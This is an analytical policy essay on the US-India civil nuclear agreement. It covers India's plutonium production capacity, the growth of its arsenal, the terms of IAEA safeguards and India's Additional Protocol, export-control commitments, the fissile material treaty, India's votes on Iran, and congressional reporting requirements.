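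Weapon designers can work around the drawbacks of reactor-grade plutonium. Mian and colleagues allow 8 kilograms of it for a simple bomb. At that rate, 1,250 kilograms a year would be enough for about 156 bombs, if India separated all of it and used it for weapons. They also cite reports that India used such plutonium in one of its 1998 tests. But K. Santhanam, a former defense scientist, argued in December 2005 that power-reactor plutonium was unsuited to weapons and that the CIRUS and Dhruva reactors could supply everything the arsenal needed.

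Anil Kakodkar, then chairman of India's Atomic Energy Commission, disagreed. In February 2006 the journalist Pallava Bagla asked him whether India's strategic needs required more plutonium than CIRUS and Dhruva made. "Yes, very clearly," he answered, adding that it would come "not from civilian reactors, but from power reactors". This is the best public evidence that India kept some power stations closed to inspectors with weapons in mind. Another of his reasons was that the breeders would need uninspected plutonium as fuel.

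The plan somewhat reduced the amount of plutonium India could make in uninspected power reactors. Mian and colleagues expected these reactors to produce about 2,000 kilograms in 2007, when several new ones were due to start, and 1,250 kilograms a year after 2014, a cut of roughly a third. Compared with the 1,450 kilograms a year India was making in 2006, the cut is only about 14 percent.

The slow schedule also left more plutonium outside inspection. By one estimate, the six working reactors on the list would make almost 4,300 kilograms between 2007 and the arrival of inspectors, and India could keep all of it outside inspection. India opened Kakrapar to inspectors two years early, which reduced that total by about 475 kilograms on the same assumptions.

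### The Kalpakkam breeder

The larger of the two breeders at Kalpakkam, the 500-megawatt Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor, is a bigger worry than any of the power stations. Its core runs on plutonium and is surrounded by a "blanket" of nearly pure uranium-238. Neutrons escaping from the core turn some of the blanket into plutonium-239 pure enough for weapons. India can therefore fuel the reactor with lower-grade plutonium from its power stations and extract weapon-grade plutonium from the blanket.

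The International Panel on Fissile Materials estimates that the breeder could make up to 140 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year if it ran at an average of 75 percent of full power. That would be enough for 28 warheads a year at the 5 kilograms per warhead that Mian and colleagues assume, or 35 at 4 kilograms per warhead. Dhruva, the reactor that now makes India's weapon plutonium, produces only 20 to 25 kilograms a year.

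These figures are for capacity, and the breeder's actual output has been far lower. Mian and colleagues expected India to finish it in 2010, but India announced only in March 2024 that it had begun loading fuel. Thirteen years of operation at the rate they estimated would have produced about 1,750 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium. India's whole stock of such plutonium is around 700 kilograms, so the delays have limited the arsenal more than anything in the separation plan has.

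Indian officials gave several reasons for keeping inspectors out of the breeder program. Singh told parliament that nothing should get in the way of research on a technology that was still developing. Kakodkar objected on principle to inspections of research India did by itself. But Germany and Japan accepted safeguards on their breeders, and Mian and colleagues found no sign that inspections had held those programs back. Kakodkar also said the program could not go on the civilian list because India needed it for both long-term energy security and "maintaining the minimum credible deterrent".

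### Imported uranium and Indian bombs

Critics of the deal also objected that, even if India never misused an inspected reactor, buying uranium for its power stations would free its own uranium for weapons.

In 2006 India was short of uranium. Mian and colleagues estimated that reactors running on Indian fuel needed about 430 tons a year, and that the weapons reactors and enrichment plants needed another 45. Indian mines produced less than 300 tons, and the government was making up the difference from a stockpile that would run out by 2007. Soon after the deal was announced, an Indian official told the BBC that the country was desperate and would have had to close reactors without it.

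The deal allowed India to buy fuel for ten heavy-water reactors: the eight it was opening to inspection and the two already under inspection at Rajasthan. Together these needed about 300 tons of uranium a year. If India also opened the mines it was planning, it would produce 450 to 500 tons a year. From 2014, it would have 75 to 125 tons left over each year after supplying the reactors that still depended on Indian uranium.

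India could use this surplus by running one of its uninspected power reactors as a weapons reactor. Operators would remove the fuel after about a seventh of the normal exposure, before much plutonium-240 had formed. A single 220-megawatt reactor run this way could make 150 to 200 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, but it would use 222 tons of uranium instead of 32. India could save about 60 of the extra 190 tons by reusing the lightly burned uranium in its other reactors. It would still need 130 tons, slightly more than the largest expected surplus.

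In a July 2006 draft, Mian and colleagues estimated the realistic gain at 60 to 100 kilograms a year. Including the breeder and Dhruva, they concluded that India could, if it chose, increase its plutonium production from about seven weapons' worth a year to 40 or 50.

The idea raised suspicion abroad, and it also had support in India. K. Subrahmanyam, who had headed the advisory board that drafted India's nuclear doctrine, wrote in December 2005 that India should call as many power reactors civilian as possible. It could then run them on imported uranium and save its own for making weapon-grade plutonium.

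### The replies

Indian officials mostly answered that the deal was never supposed to limit their weapons. According to the separation plan, both governments had agreed that its purpose was "not to constrain India's strategic programme". This is a fair answer to the charge that India broke its word, but it doesn't address the critics' main point, that the United States would be helping the weapons program indirectly. On that, Indian leaders said they wanted only a "credible minimum" deterrent, though they did not say how many warheads that meant.

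Tellis (2006), in the Carnegie Endowment study *Atoms for War*, made a more direct rebuttal. India was separating only 24 to 40 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, well below its capacity, so it was evidently not trying to build as many bombs as it could. Tellis calculated that India could make over 2,000 additional warheads during the lifetimes of its uninspected power reactors by using a quarter of each reactor's core for weapon-grade plutonium. These reactors and India's military reactors would need at most about 30,000 tons of uranium, and India had about 78,000 tons in the ground. India's uranium shortage came from slow mining and milling, which it was already fixing.

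His point about India's intentions is persuasive. Rajaraman, who worked on the calculations with Mian, also doubted that India had made the deal to build a much larger arsenal. He thought a couple of dozen warheads would deter any rational enemy, and that India already had far more plutonium than it needed. But he blamed his own government for giving the opposite impression when it cited national security as the reason for keeping the breeder and eight power reactors closed to inspectors.

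Tellis's argument that India could make 2,000 more warheads with or without imported uranium is weaker. Uranium in the ground cannot fuel a reactor, and local opposition was blocking some of the new mines. As long as mining lagged behind demand, each imported ton freed a ton of India's own uranium for use elsewhere. His argument is also a problem for the deal's defenders, because if he is right, the separation plan did little to limit India's arsenal.

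### What the growth of the arsenal shows

India publishes no figure for its arsenal, so all estimates come from outsiders. Mian and colleagues cited an estimate of 40 to 50 warheads around the time of the deal. Kristensen and Norris (2012) estimated 80 to 100 in *New Nuclear Notebook*, and the Federation of American Scientists (2024) estimated 172. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated 180 for 2025 and 190 for January 2026, according to The Week's *India expands nuclear arsenal to 190 warheads, deploys some for first time* (2026). In September 2026 the Federation also estimated about 190, and it calculated that India had enough military plutonium for 140 to 225 warheads, as reported in The Week's *How big is India's nuclear arsenal* (2026).

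If these estimates are roughly right, the arsenal has about quadrupled since the deal. The separation plan did not keep India from making more bombs, but India had never promised to stop making them.

It is much less clear that the deal caused the growth. In 2006 India already had about 500 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium, enough for 100 warheads at 5 kilograms each, or roughly twice as many as it had apparently assembled. CIRUS could have added 45 kilograms before it closed, and Dhruva 400 to 500 kilograms over the next 20 years. With the existing stock, that would be enough for 190 to 210 warheads without any plutonium from power stations or the breeder.

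The International Panel on Fissile Materials gives a lower estimate of the current stock, 0.7 ± 0.16 tons. Divided among 190 warheads, that is 3.7 kilograms each, a modest but plausible amount, so the lower figure does not require another source of plutonium either. The Institute for Science and International Security (2015), however, thinks that a small part of India's weapon plutonium came from power reactors.

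Dhruva also did not need the uranium that imports freed. It uses about 29 tons a year, less than a tenth of what Indian mines were producing even during the shortage. Without the deal, India could have kept Dhruva running and left its power stations short of fuel. Imports spared India blackouts and made a much faster buildup possible, but the buildup that seems to have happened did not depend on them.

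This reasoning has limits because *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) bases its estimates mainly on a country's visible missiles and aircraft and on how much bomb material it has probably made. If India had secretly used a power reactor to make weapon-grade plutonium, the estimate for India might be too low, and the match with Dhruva's output would be misleading. Inspectors could settle the question only by visiting the reactors that India kept closed to them.

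Pakistan has to plan without knowing how much plutonium India will use in weapons. In April 2006 the body that controls Pakistan's nuclear weapons said that India's nuclear deal with the United States would let India make large amounts of bomb material in uninspected reactors, and that Pakistan would meet its own needs for deterrence. Ahmed argues that Pakistani planners must consider everything India could make, including plutonium that has not yet been separated from spent fuel. Pakistan may therefore build more bombs in response to plutonium that India never uses in weapons.

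## What inspectors may check in India

India's agreement with the IAEA gives inspectors strong rights at the facilities India lists and very few anywhere else. The *Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2009), also known as INFCIRC/754, had a blank list of facilities when the two sides signed it in February 2009. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the agency, called it an "umbrella agreement" in the IAEA's *Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* because India can add facilities later without negotiating a new agreement.

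### Listing, reporting and inspection

India decides which facilities to list, on its "sole determination", and lists each one by writing to the IAEA. Safeguards begin on the day the letter arrives, and India then has four weeks to send an inventory of the nuclear material at the facility. The agency also reviews the facility's design to make sure it can monitor it. If India considers a drawing sensitive, inspectors must study it in India.

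Safeguards can also follow material into an unlisted plant. Before moving inspected uranium or plutonium to such a plant, India must tell the IAEA and wait for the agency to arrange monitoring. Inspectors' rights there last only as long as the material stays. Imports come under the agreement only if India's deal with the supplier requires it. Carlson (2015) points out in *Nonproliferation Benefits of India Deal Remain Elusive* that the NPT obliges India's established uranium suppliers to insist on safeguards, but that outsiders don't know whether all of them do.

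India reports what material each listed plant received, sent out and still holds, and how it operated the plant. It reports on reactors between 2 and 12 times a year, and on reprocessing and fuel plants every month. India must also report without delay if it has good reason to think that more material is missing than normal handling losses would explain.

The number of inspections depends on how much nuclear material a plant holds, handles or could produce, measured in "effective kilograms". One effective kilogram equals a kilogram of plutonium or ten tons of natural uranium. A reactor rated between one and five effective kilograms gets at most one routine inspection a year. At a reactor rated above 60, inspectors have a right of access at all times and can arrive unannounced where effective safeguards require it. India's standard power reactors are well above 60. A 220-megawatt reactor can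 make about 117 kilograms of plutonium a year, at the rate the International Panel on Fissile Materials estimates for the unlisted reactors.

Inspectors may audit the records, measure and sample the material, and test the plant's instruments. They may also make a special inspection if a report looks wrong or something unforeseen happens. But even a special inspection is limited to items the agreement covers, and the agency must not interfere with anything India developed independently "for its own purposes". An inspector who suspected spent fuel had gone from a listed reactor to an unlisted plant next door could demand an explanation, but would have no clear right to search the plant.

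### If the IAEA finds a problem

The agency may not draw a conclusion about any open question until India has had an opportunity to clarify it, and the agreement sets no deadline for India's answer. The Board of Governors, which has 35 member states, then decides whether India has broken the agreement. If it finds a breach, it must call on India to correct it. If India doesn't do so within "a reasonable time", the Board may impose the penalties in the IAEA's statute, which include suspending nuclear assistance and calling for the return of supplied material and equipment.

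A political body has to rule before anything happens, as with most of the conditions in these bargains. The Board can act more easily than the Nuclear Suppliers Group because it can decide by vote and no single member has a veto.

### How material can leave

A listed facility can leave safeguards only after India and the IAEA jointly determine that it is no longer usable for any nuclear activity relevant to safeguards. Carlson, generally a critic of the deal, considers this one of its strengths.

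Material can leave safeguards more easily. Safeguards end once India has used it up, diluted it beyond use or returned it to the supplier under certain conditions. With the IAEA's agreement, India may also swap it for unsafeguarded material of the same element. The replacement must contain at least as much fissile material, in a similar or higher concentration. Swapping therefore offers little help to a weapons program, since India could withdraw weapon-grade plutonium only by replacing it with plutonium about as pure.

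The rule on mixed fuel is looser. If inspected material supplies less than 30 percent of the fissile isotopes in an unlisted reactor, only the matching share of the new plutonium comes under safeguards. If inspected material supplied one-fifth of the fissile isotopes in an unlisted breeder that made 100 kilograms of new plutonium, India would have to keep 20 kilograms under safeguards and could use the other 80 in weapons. If the share were 30 percent or more, all 100 kilograms would stay under safeguards. The proportional split may understate the contribution of the inspected material, because the breeder might not have had enough fuel to run without it.

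India is not known to have used this rule. Outsiders would have trouble finding out, because the IAEA is allowed to publish little more than a summary list of the items under safeguards, and only if the Board agrees. According to Carlson, the agreements of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states do not allow inspected material into uninspected plants at all. Robertson and Carlson want India to give up this kind of option.

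### "Corrective measures"

The preamble says that India "may take corrective measures to ensure uninterrupted operation" of its civilian reactors if foreign fuel supplies are disrupted, but doesn't specify the measures. It also calls reliable access to foreign fuel an "essential basis" of India's consent to inspections. The worry in 2008 was that India would test a bomb, suppliers would cut off its fuel, and India would respond by removing reactors from safeguards.

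The wording hid a disagreement over whether inspections depended on fuel supply. Rust (2008), in *Questions Linger about India's Safeguards*, explains that India tied inspections to a lifetime supply of fuel, while American law required inspections to continue even if a nuclear test ended the supply. Rust, a former State Department official, complained that neither government would explain how it read the text. The Bush administration asked Congress not to release its unclassified answers to more than 40 questions about the deal.

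Two days before the Board voted, *IAEA-Indian Nuclear Safeguards Agreement* (2008) argued that India had no right to withdraw anything from safeguards on its own. Kimball, McGoldrick and Scheinman considered the preamble non-binding, and the binding articles require a joint decision before a facility can leave safeguards. Paragraph 29 also refers to a 1973 IAEA document, GOV/1621, which they read as keeping material under safeguards until the agency finds that it no longer matters for safeguards purposes. They wanted India to accept this interpretation publicly before the vote, or the Board to amend the text.

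The Board did not insist on either. The American ambassador, Schulte (2008), had already called the text "a solid agreement" in *US Ambassador Gregory L. Schulte remarks on nuclear cooperation with India*. On August 1, 32 of the Board's 35 members made statements, and the Board then approved the text by consensus, according to WikiLeaks' *Cable 08UNVIEVIENNA437* (2008). Many members used their statements to record their own reading of the text.

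India did the same immediately after the vote. Anil Kakodkar, the head of its Atomic Energy Commission, said that the agreement "speaks for itself" and that everyone should read it "as an integral whole". The journalist Varadarajan (2008), in *India, the IAEA and the art of ‘reservation’*, explained that Kakodkar was insisting that the preamble counted, after some governments had dismissed it as having no practical force. Varadarajan concluded that India's right to take corrective measures was "legally protected". He cited paragraph 29, the same one Kimball and his co-authors relied on, as letting India press for the withdrawal of an Indian-built reactor.

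Both sides could quote ElBaradei. He told the Board that safeguards could end only on the conditions in the agreement itself, and that the preamble provided "contextual background". But he also used the phrase "integral whole" and added that the general rules of international law applied. Rust reports that he specifically mentioned *rebus sic stantibus*, the rule that an obligation may lapse if circumstances change fundamentally. Rust thought this tended to support India.

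The principle of changed circumstances probably helps India less than Rust feared. Its standard statement, Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and the preamble to India's safeguards agreement explicitly mentions a possible fuel cutoff. An Indian lawyer could answer that Article 62 also uses the words "essential basis", but would still have to explain how the cutoff was unforeseen.

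Kimball and colleagues have the better argument about reactors already on the list. The preamble can help to interpret the articles that follow, but it refers to measures to keep reactors running, and removing inspectors does not produce fuel. India could buy from another supplier, draw on a reserve or load its own uranium, all with inspectors present. If it used its own uranium, the resulting plutonium would come under safeguards. That might tempt India to withdraw the reactor, but it doesn't give India the right to do so.

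India had much more freedom before it listed a facility. It had to file its declaration of civilian facilities only once it judged that "all conditions conducive" to the agreement's purpose were in place, so it could have withheld reactors if fuel deals disappointed it. Since India finished listing the promised reactors in 2014, that leverage has applied only to future facilities. The IAEA's *Agreement Between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, an online index of changes to the list, shows additions as late as January 2023 and no notice of a withdrawal.

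### The Additional Protocol

India had also promised an Additional Protocol, which normally gives inspectors more information and wider access. When the Board approved a Model Protocol in 1997, it decided that states with comprehensive safeguards were to follow the model, but that the five recognized nuclear-weapon states and "other States" could choose which measures to accept. According to Varadarajan's *India and the Additional Protocol* (2009), an Indian delegate had introduced the wording about other states.

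India made full use of it. Crail reports in *IAEA Approves India Additional Protocol* that India sent the agency a letter in September 2008 naming the measures it would accept. The table compares India's protocol with the model protocol described in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol*.

| | Model Protocol | India's protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | The whole fuel cycle, from uranium mines to nuclear waste | Exports only |
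| Access to undeclared sites | Yes, usually at 24 hours' notice | None |
| Environmental sampling | Yes, to look for traces of undeclared work | None |
| Fuel-cycle research | Reports, which the IAEA can check | No reports |
| Export reports | Yes | Yes, including uranium above 10 tons a year and thorium above 20 |

The International Panel on Fissile Materials counts 30 specific reporting duties in the model protocol and apparently one new duty for India. Varadarajan, who had a copy of India's protocol, also found that its reporting duties cover only exports. The panel mentions only uranium and thorium exports, while Varadarajan and Crail describe nuclear exports more broadly. If India's protocol also covers equipment exports, a strict count would give India two new duties, still far fewer than the 30 in the model.

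The count does leave out some duties unrelated to reporting. The IAEA's *India's Additional Protocol Enters Into Force* (2014) lists provisions on approving inspectors, giving them visas and letting the agency use its communications systems. The last of these has some practical value, because monitoring devices in listed plants can send their data to the IAEA without an inspector having to collect it.

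India's protocol requires much less reporting than Myanmar's, which Myanmar has signed but had not brought into force by late 2024. A declaration form from DAE Myanmar (2018) covers holdings of uranium and thorium, waste containing plutonium, and nuclear plans for the next ten years. India's protocol requires none of this information. It also states that it must not hinder any activity involving material outside safeguards.

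In June 2014, the analysts Robert Kelley and Brian Cloughley reported that India might be building a new uranium plant near its enrichment site at Mysore. The IAEA had no right to visit the plant or take samples there, whereas in a country with the Model Protocol it could have asked for access within a day or so and taken samples.

India ratified its protocol that same month, five years after signing it, and it took effect on July 25. Arms Control Law's *India Finally Ratifies its Additional Protocol, but Does it Mean Anything?* suggests that the Mysore report scared India into ratifying. More likely, India acted because the Nuclear Suppliers Group was about to meet, reportedly with India's bid for membership on the agenda. Sethi, in *Indian Ratification Of The Additional Protocol*, calls the Mysore report's timing "mischievous". She says the plant had been public knowledge for decades and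 makes fuel for submarines.

### Did the protocol keep India's promise?

In 2005 India promised an additional protocol for its civilian facilities. Carlson calls the result a "blatant dishonoring of a specific commitment" because it applies to no facilities at all. That goes slightly too far, since its rules on visas and data transmission help inspectors at listed plants. Varadarajan answers that India had promised "an additional protocol" and delivered one, and that the 2005 statement gave Washington no say over its contents. In the Hyde Act, Congress required only "substantial progress" toward a protocol before trade could start, though the protocol was meant to apply to India's civil program.

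India's defenders also argue that the Model Protocol is the wrong standard. A reader commenting on Arms Control Law's article argued that the model exists to find undeclared nuclear work, a goal that has no meaning in a country known to have military plants outside safeguards. If inspectors found a secret enrichment plant in India, it would be something India never promised not to build. Sethi adds that the weapon states' own protocols limit access on grounds of national security.

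This reply justifies keeping inspectors out of military sites, but India's protocol omits much more. The United States accepted most of the model protocol but reserved the right to exclude activities of direct national security significance. India could have done the same and still reported on research and imports in its civilian program. Even Russia and China, whose protocols give inspectors no physical access, must report on fuel-cycle work with countries that have no nuclear weapons. Varadarajan, who admired India's negotiators, agreed that India's terms were lighter than those of all five weapon states.

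On February 27, 2009, the US mission in Vienna cabled that India's draft protocol did not go even as far as Russia's and China's. It reported that the IAEA's safeguards and legal offices thought the text set a bad precedent "for not only Pakistan, but Brazil". Agency officials told the mission that India had removed much of what they had proposed, and they felt they had wasted their time. Vilmos Cserveny, a senior official, conceded that some would call it a "Mickey Mouse" protocol, but thought it still brought India closer to the nonproliferation mainstream.

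The Board approved the protocol on March 3, five days after its members received it. The IAEA's *Record of the 1230th Meeting* (2009) shows that Switzerland and Ireland complained about the short notice. ElBaradei replied that the Board could have postponed the matter. Schulte, whose mission had sent the cable four days earlier, welcomed India's step and did not mention precedent.

The feared precedent has had little visible effect so far. As of October 2024, the James Martin Center listed Pakistan and Brazil among the countries that had not begun negotiating a protocol. Brazil would have trouble claiming India's terms because it has comprehensive safeguards, and the Board made the full model protocol the standard for such states. Pakistan, like India, does not have comprehensive safeguards and could reasonably ask for the same treatment.

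### What the IAEA concludes each year

The IAEA's yearly finding on India covers only the items under safeguards. For 2024, the agency concluded that these items had stayed in peaceful use, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The finding is meaningful for India's listed reactors because inspectors there have the access they would need to notice missing fuel.

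The IAEA doesn't inspect the rest of India's program and has no duty to. In other countries, it has looked without finding an answer. For 61 other states in 2024, the agency said it was still evaluating whether they had undeclared material. In Iran in 2025, it could not draw a conclusion even about some material that Iran had previously declared, and the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, called this a matter of "grave concern". The IAEA can't give this kind of warning about India's uninspected plants. If India had doubled the output of Dhruva, its main weapons reactor, or shut it down, the IAEA's sentence about India would have been the same. That sentence also wouldn't mention the 80 kilograms of plutonium in the breeder example, because the agreement would let India keep them outside safeguards.

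## India's promises on exports, sensitive technology and a fissile material treaty

In July 2005 India also made promises that IAEA inspectors would have little part in checking. It promised to match its export controls to the guidelines of the NSG and of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a group of states that restrict sales of missiles and missile parts. It would not transfer enrichment or reprocessing technology to states that lacked it, and it would work with the United States toward a treaty to end the production of fissile material (plutonium and highly enriched uranium) for weapons.

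According to the Congressional Research Service, India's embassy described all of these promises as existing policies that India had "reiterated". Robert Einhorn, a nonproliferation expert who later joined the State Department, told a House committee much the same about several of them. India therefore did not have to change much to keep them. They still had some value, because a government that drops a policy it has promised to continue breaks its word.

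### The seven findings

In the Hyde Act, the U.S. Congress turned India's promises into seven findings that the President had to make before he could waive the law for India. President Bush made all of them on September 10, 2008.

| Required finding | What Bush could point to | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| India has provided a credible separation plan and declared its civilian facilities to the IAEA | India sent the IAEA a copy of its 2006 plan in July 2008 | This was not yet the formal declaration under the safeguards agreement |
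| India and the IAEA have taken all legal steps short of signing a permanent safeguards agreement | The IAEA's board approved the text on August 1 | India did not sign until February 2009 |
| They are making "substantial progress" toward an Additional Protocol | The IAEA's head agreed that they were | The finished protocol required reports only on exports |
| India is "working actively" with Washington for an early treaty on fissile material | India repeated its support for talks | India kept producing the material |
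| India is supporting efforts to stop the spread of enrichment and reprocessing technology | India said it would not be a source of it | India gave up no known sales |
| India is taking "the necessary steps" to secure sensitive technology | A 2005 export law and two letters adopting the guidelines | Congress set no measure of "effective enforcement" |
| The NSG has agreed by consensus to permit supply to India | It did so that month | The decision belonged to other governments |

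Bush's published determination repeats the law almost word for word. He gave his reasons in a separate report, which the White House sent to Congress with the agreement (The White House, 2008).

Congress deliberately made the findings easy to make. In their joint report on the bill, House and Senate negotiators wrote that they had allowed "significant latitude" and that none of the conditions was "onerous". They set no rigorous measurements or deadlines. The President had to make the findings only once. If India had stopped "working actively" on a treaty a month later, he would not have had to withdraw anything, and Congress would have had to learn of the change from later reports.

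### Export controls

India passed a law in 2005 against the spread of weapons of mass destruction and the means to deliver them. The State Department judged in 2008 that India's export controls matched the NSG and MTCR guidelines as they stood in 2005, and that India could keep up with later changes.

India was slower to commit to the guidelines, which change from time to time without a vote for countries outside the groups. In July 2008 the Indian government told critics of the deal that the MTCR was "still under discussion", according to Rediff. But Bush needed India's adherence for his sixth finding. India sent a letter adopting the NSG guidelines on September 8 and one adopting the MTCR guidelines on September 9, and Bush made the finding the next day.

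It is harder to judge how well India has enforced its rules. India must tell the IAEA about nuclear exports, but those reports contain only what the Indian government knows and chooses to declare. Otherwise a breach would probably come to light through American intelligence, which had already produced a few cases:

- In September 2004 the United States imposed sanctions on two former heads of India's nuclear power company over dealings with Iran. Reports suggested that they had passed on ways to extract tritium from heavy-water reactors. India protested that the work had been part of an IAEA assistance program, and Washington lifted the sanctions on one of the men in 2005.
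- In December 2005 and July 2006 it imposed sanctions on four Indian chemical companies under laws aimed at Iran's weapons programs.

The chemical cases came after India made its promise, and the second pair came while Congress was debating the Hyde Act. These cases probably did not break the promise, which covered only nuclear and missile guidelines. The Congressional Research Service concluded that most of the evidence showed restraint, despite a few isolated sanctions, and that India's promise might therefore be "little more than a formality".

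### Three groups that admitted India and one that did not

India later went further than the Hyde Act required. In 2010 the Obama administration said it would support Indian membership in four export control groups, and India joined three of them:

- the MTCR in June 2016
- the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and goods with both civilian and military uses, in December 2017
- the Australia Group, which covers materials for chemical and biological weapons, in January 2018.

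In the Hyde Act, Congress made it American policy to get India to announce that it would follow the rules of the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Australia Group, but did not make this a condition of trade.

The NSG discussed India's membership in 2011 and 2012 without reaching a decision. India formally applied in May 2016, but the group did not admit it at its meeting in Seoul that June. China led the opposition, arguing that members should belong to the NPT. All four groups admit members by consensus, but China belongs only to the NSG, so it could not block India in the other three. India's admission to those three but not to the NSG is therefore weak evidence about its export record.

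India was still outside the 48-member NSG when Prime Minister Narendra Modi paid a state visit to Slovakia. India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms* reports that the Slovak government reaffirmed its "constructive approach" to Indian membership. India has promised to follow rules written by a group it does not belong to. The NSG's chair is supposed to consult India about changes to those rules, but membership would let India veto them, along with any later attempt by the group to cut off its supplies.

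### Enrichment and reprocessing technology

External Affairs Minister Pranab Mukherjee repeated this promise on September 5, 2008, while the NSG was deciding on India's exemption. He said that India would "not be the source of proliferation of sensitive technologies" and that it supported efforts to keep them from states that did not have them.

India is not known to have sold an enrichment or reprocessing plant. The main doubt concerns leaks. In March 2006 David Albright, head of the Institute for Science and International Security, reported that India might be revealing centrifuge designs when it bought parts. Indian agencies advertised for suppliers and gave blueprints to companies that showed interest, so a company, or someone posing as one, could get the drawings without making a part. In 2008 his institute described Indian sales of centrifuge-related documents.

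It is not clear that anyone used these documents to build a centrifuge. If someone did, India could say it had never "transferred" the technology, since the promise did not mention careless purchasing. The American agreement did not change how India buys parts.

The promise concerned exports to states without the technology, so it did not cover exports to India, which already had enrichment and reprocessing plants. But Congress made it American policy to restrict such exports further, "including to India". Howard Berman, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, voted for the final agreement in 2008 partly because Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice had personally promised him that she would seek an NSG ban on sales of this technology to countries outside the NPT.

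In June 2011 the NSG agreed that buyers of enrichment and reprocessing technology must be NPT members in good standing. This was one of the clearest international limits on transfers of that technology adopted after India promised to support them, and it excluded India because India is not an NPT member.

### The fissile material treaty

India promised to work for a fissile material treaty, but it did not promise to stop making bomb material. Prime Minister Singh told parliament in August 2006, "We are not willing to accept a moratorium on the production of fissile material." He said India would join only a treaty that was multilateral, non-discriminatory and internationally verifiable.

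Robert Joseph of the State Department said in 2005 that the administration still wanted India to curtail production of fissile material for weapons but would "not insist on it" as part of the deal. Critics thought it should have insisted, since India was asking for treatment much like that of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, and all of them except China had formally stopped such production.

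India wanted the treaty to be negotiated in the Conference on Disarmament, a body of 65 countries in Geneva that acts only by consensus. Any member can therefore block negotiations, as Pakistan has since 2009. Pakistan argues that a ban on new production would lock in India's larger stock of fissile material, and that India's nuclear deal with the United States made this imbalance worse. If so, the deal gave Pakistan another reason to block the treaty that it committed India to support.

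India and the United States disagreed on whether the fissile material treaty should include international verification. Singh said India required it, but the draft that the Bush administration presented in Geneva in May 2006 had none. Two years later, Bush nevertheless found that India was "working actively" with Washington for the treaty's "early conclusion".

The deadlock made India's promise to support a fissile material treaty easy to keep. India could vote for talks and send diplomats to Geneva while its Dhruva reactor went on making plutonium for weapons. It did not need to obstruct progress because Pakistan was already doing so. If negotiations had succeeded, India would have had to choose between ending production and openly abandoning the treaty.

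Washington could have tested India's sincerity by asking for something that did not depend on Pakistan, such as a date by which India would stop producing fissile material for weapons. The Hyde Act came close by requiring the President to report what he was doing to encourage India to name such a date, but it did not require India to name one.

Congress also hoped that India, Pakistan and China would jointly stop producing fissile material for weapons. Until then, it wanted India not to increase production outside safeguards. India may have done this for plutonium, since it has closed the CIRUS reactor, but outsiders cannot check the reactors it has not listed for safeguards. Even at a steady rate, production adds to India's stock every year.

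### Help against Iran

The July 2005 list of Indian commitments did not cover Iran's nuclear program, but many members of Congress expected India to help contain it. The Senate's version of the Hyde Act would have required an eighth finding, that India was "fully and actively participating" in efforts to dissuade, sanction and contain Iran. Senator Tom Harkin proposed it, and no senator objected. The negotiators on the final bill required reports on the subject instead. They also kept a passage saying that nuclear cooperation made sense with a country whose foreign policy was "congruent to that of the United States", but only as a nonbinding opinion of Congress.

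India's votes on the IAEA's board suggest that the expectation had some effect. On September 24, 2005, two months after the joint statement, the board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. India voted in favor, while most members of the Non-Aligned Movement, the bloc of developing countries it had long helped to lead, abstained. Yet India said it did not agree that Iran was noncompliant, and that it supported the resolution because it kept the matter away from the UN Security Council.

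In late January 2006 the American ambassador, David Mulford, told the press that Congress would not approve the nuclear deal unless India supported the United States on Iran. On February 4 the board voted to report Iran to the Security Council. India again voted in favor, although it had praised the earlier resolution for avoiding that step.

Given the timing, American pressure is the most likely explanation for the change. But Indian officials also said they did not want Iran to have nuclear weapons, and Iran had meanwhile resumed some enrichment work. India's support was also limited. In September 2006 it joined a Non-Aligned summit statement backing Iran's "choices and decisions" on nuclear technology, including the fuel cycle.

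India voted against Iran again in November 2009, when the American agreement was already in force and Congress could no longer withhold its approval. But in June 2022 India abstained, with Libya and Pakistan, on a resolution criticizing Iran's lack of cooperation. The board adopted another resolution by 19 votes to 3 in November 2025, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. In September 2026 it voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council again, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. China, Niger and Russia cast the only opposing votes both times, so India did not oppose either resolution.

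Many Indians resented the link between the agreement and India's votes on Iran. Critics warned that Washington could end the agreement if India did not follow American foreign policy. The government replied that India had "its own independent foreign policy" and that the Hyde Act was a domestic American law with no bearing on it. The government was right about the law, because no part of the act ends trade over a disagreement about Iran, but the critics had a better case about the politics, since Mulford had said openly that the votes were connected to the agreement.

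### The reports to Congress

Congress relied on reports to follow what it had declined to make a condition. Within 180 days of the agreement's entry into force, and every year after that, the President was to send an account of India's conduct. It had to cover, among other things:

- whether India was fully complying with its commitments, and what Washington had done about any problems
- whether India was fully helping against Iran and, if not, how the United States had tried to change that
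- how much uranium India had mined and how much had probably gone to weapons
- how fast India was making fissile material and nuclear weapons
- whether imported uranium had affected the rate of weapons production.

The first report was due on June 4, 2009. Obama sent it on July 20, about six weeks late, with a separate classified annex (Obama 2009, *Letter from the President regarding US-India Nuclear Agreement*). In April 2010 he made the Secretary of State responsible for the reports. It is unclear whether Congress has received one every year since.

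The act requires the main text of the report to Congress to be unclassified, but it doesn't require the government to publish it. A separate 2008 law required a report every six months on American efforts to tighten the rules for enrichment and reprocessing exports. When Obama sent one of these reports to Congress, Deccan Herald noted that its contents were not public.

The law therefore required American officials to say every year whether imported uranium was helping India's weapons program, a disputed question. Any figures they gave for India's weapons production probably went into the classified annex.

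## India's testing moratorium and the American termination clause

India's promise not to test nuclear weapons carries a clearer penalty than any of its other promises. If the President determines that India has tested, the waivers that made American nuclear trade with India legal end. India had stopped testing long before Congress wrote that penalty. It exploded five devices under the desert at Pokhran, in Rajasthan, on May 11 and 13, 1998. Later that month, Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee's government told parliament that India would now observe a voluntary moratorium.

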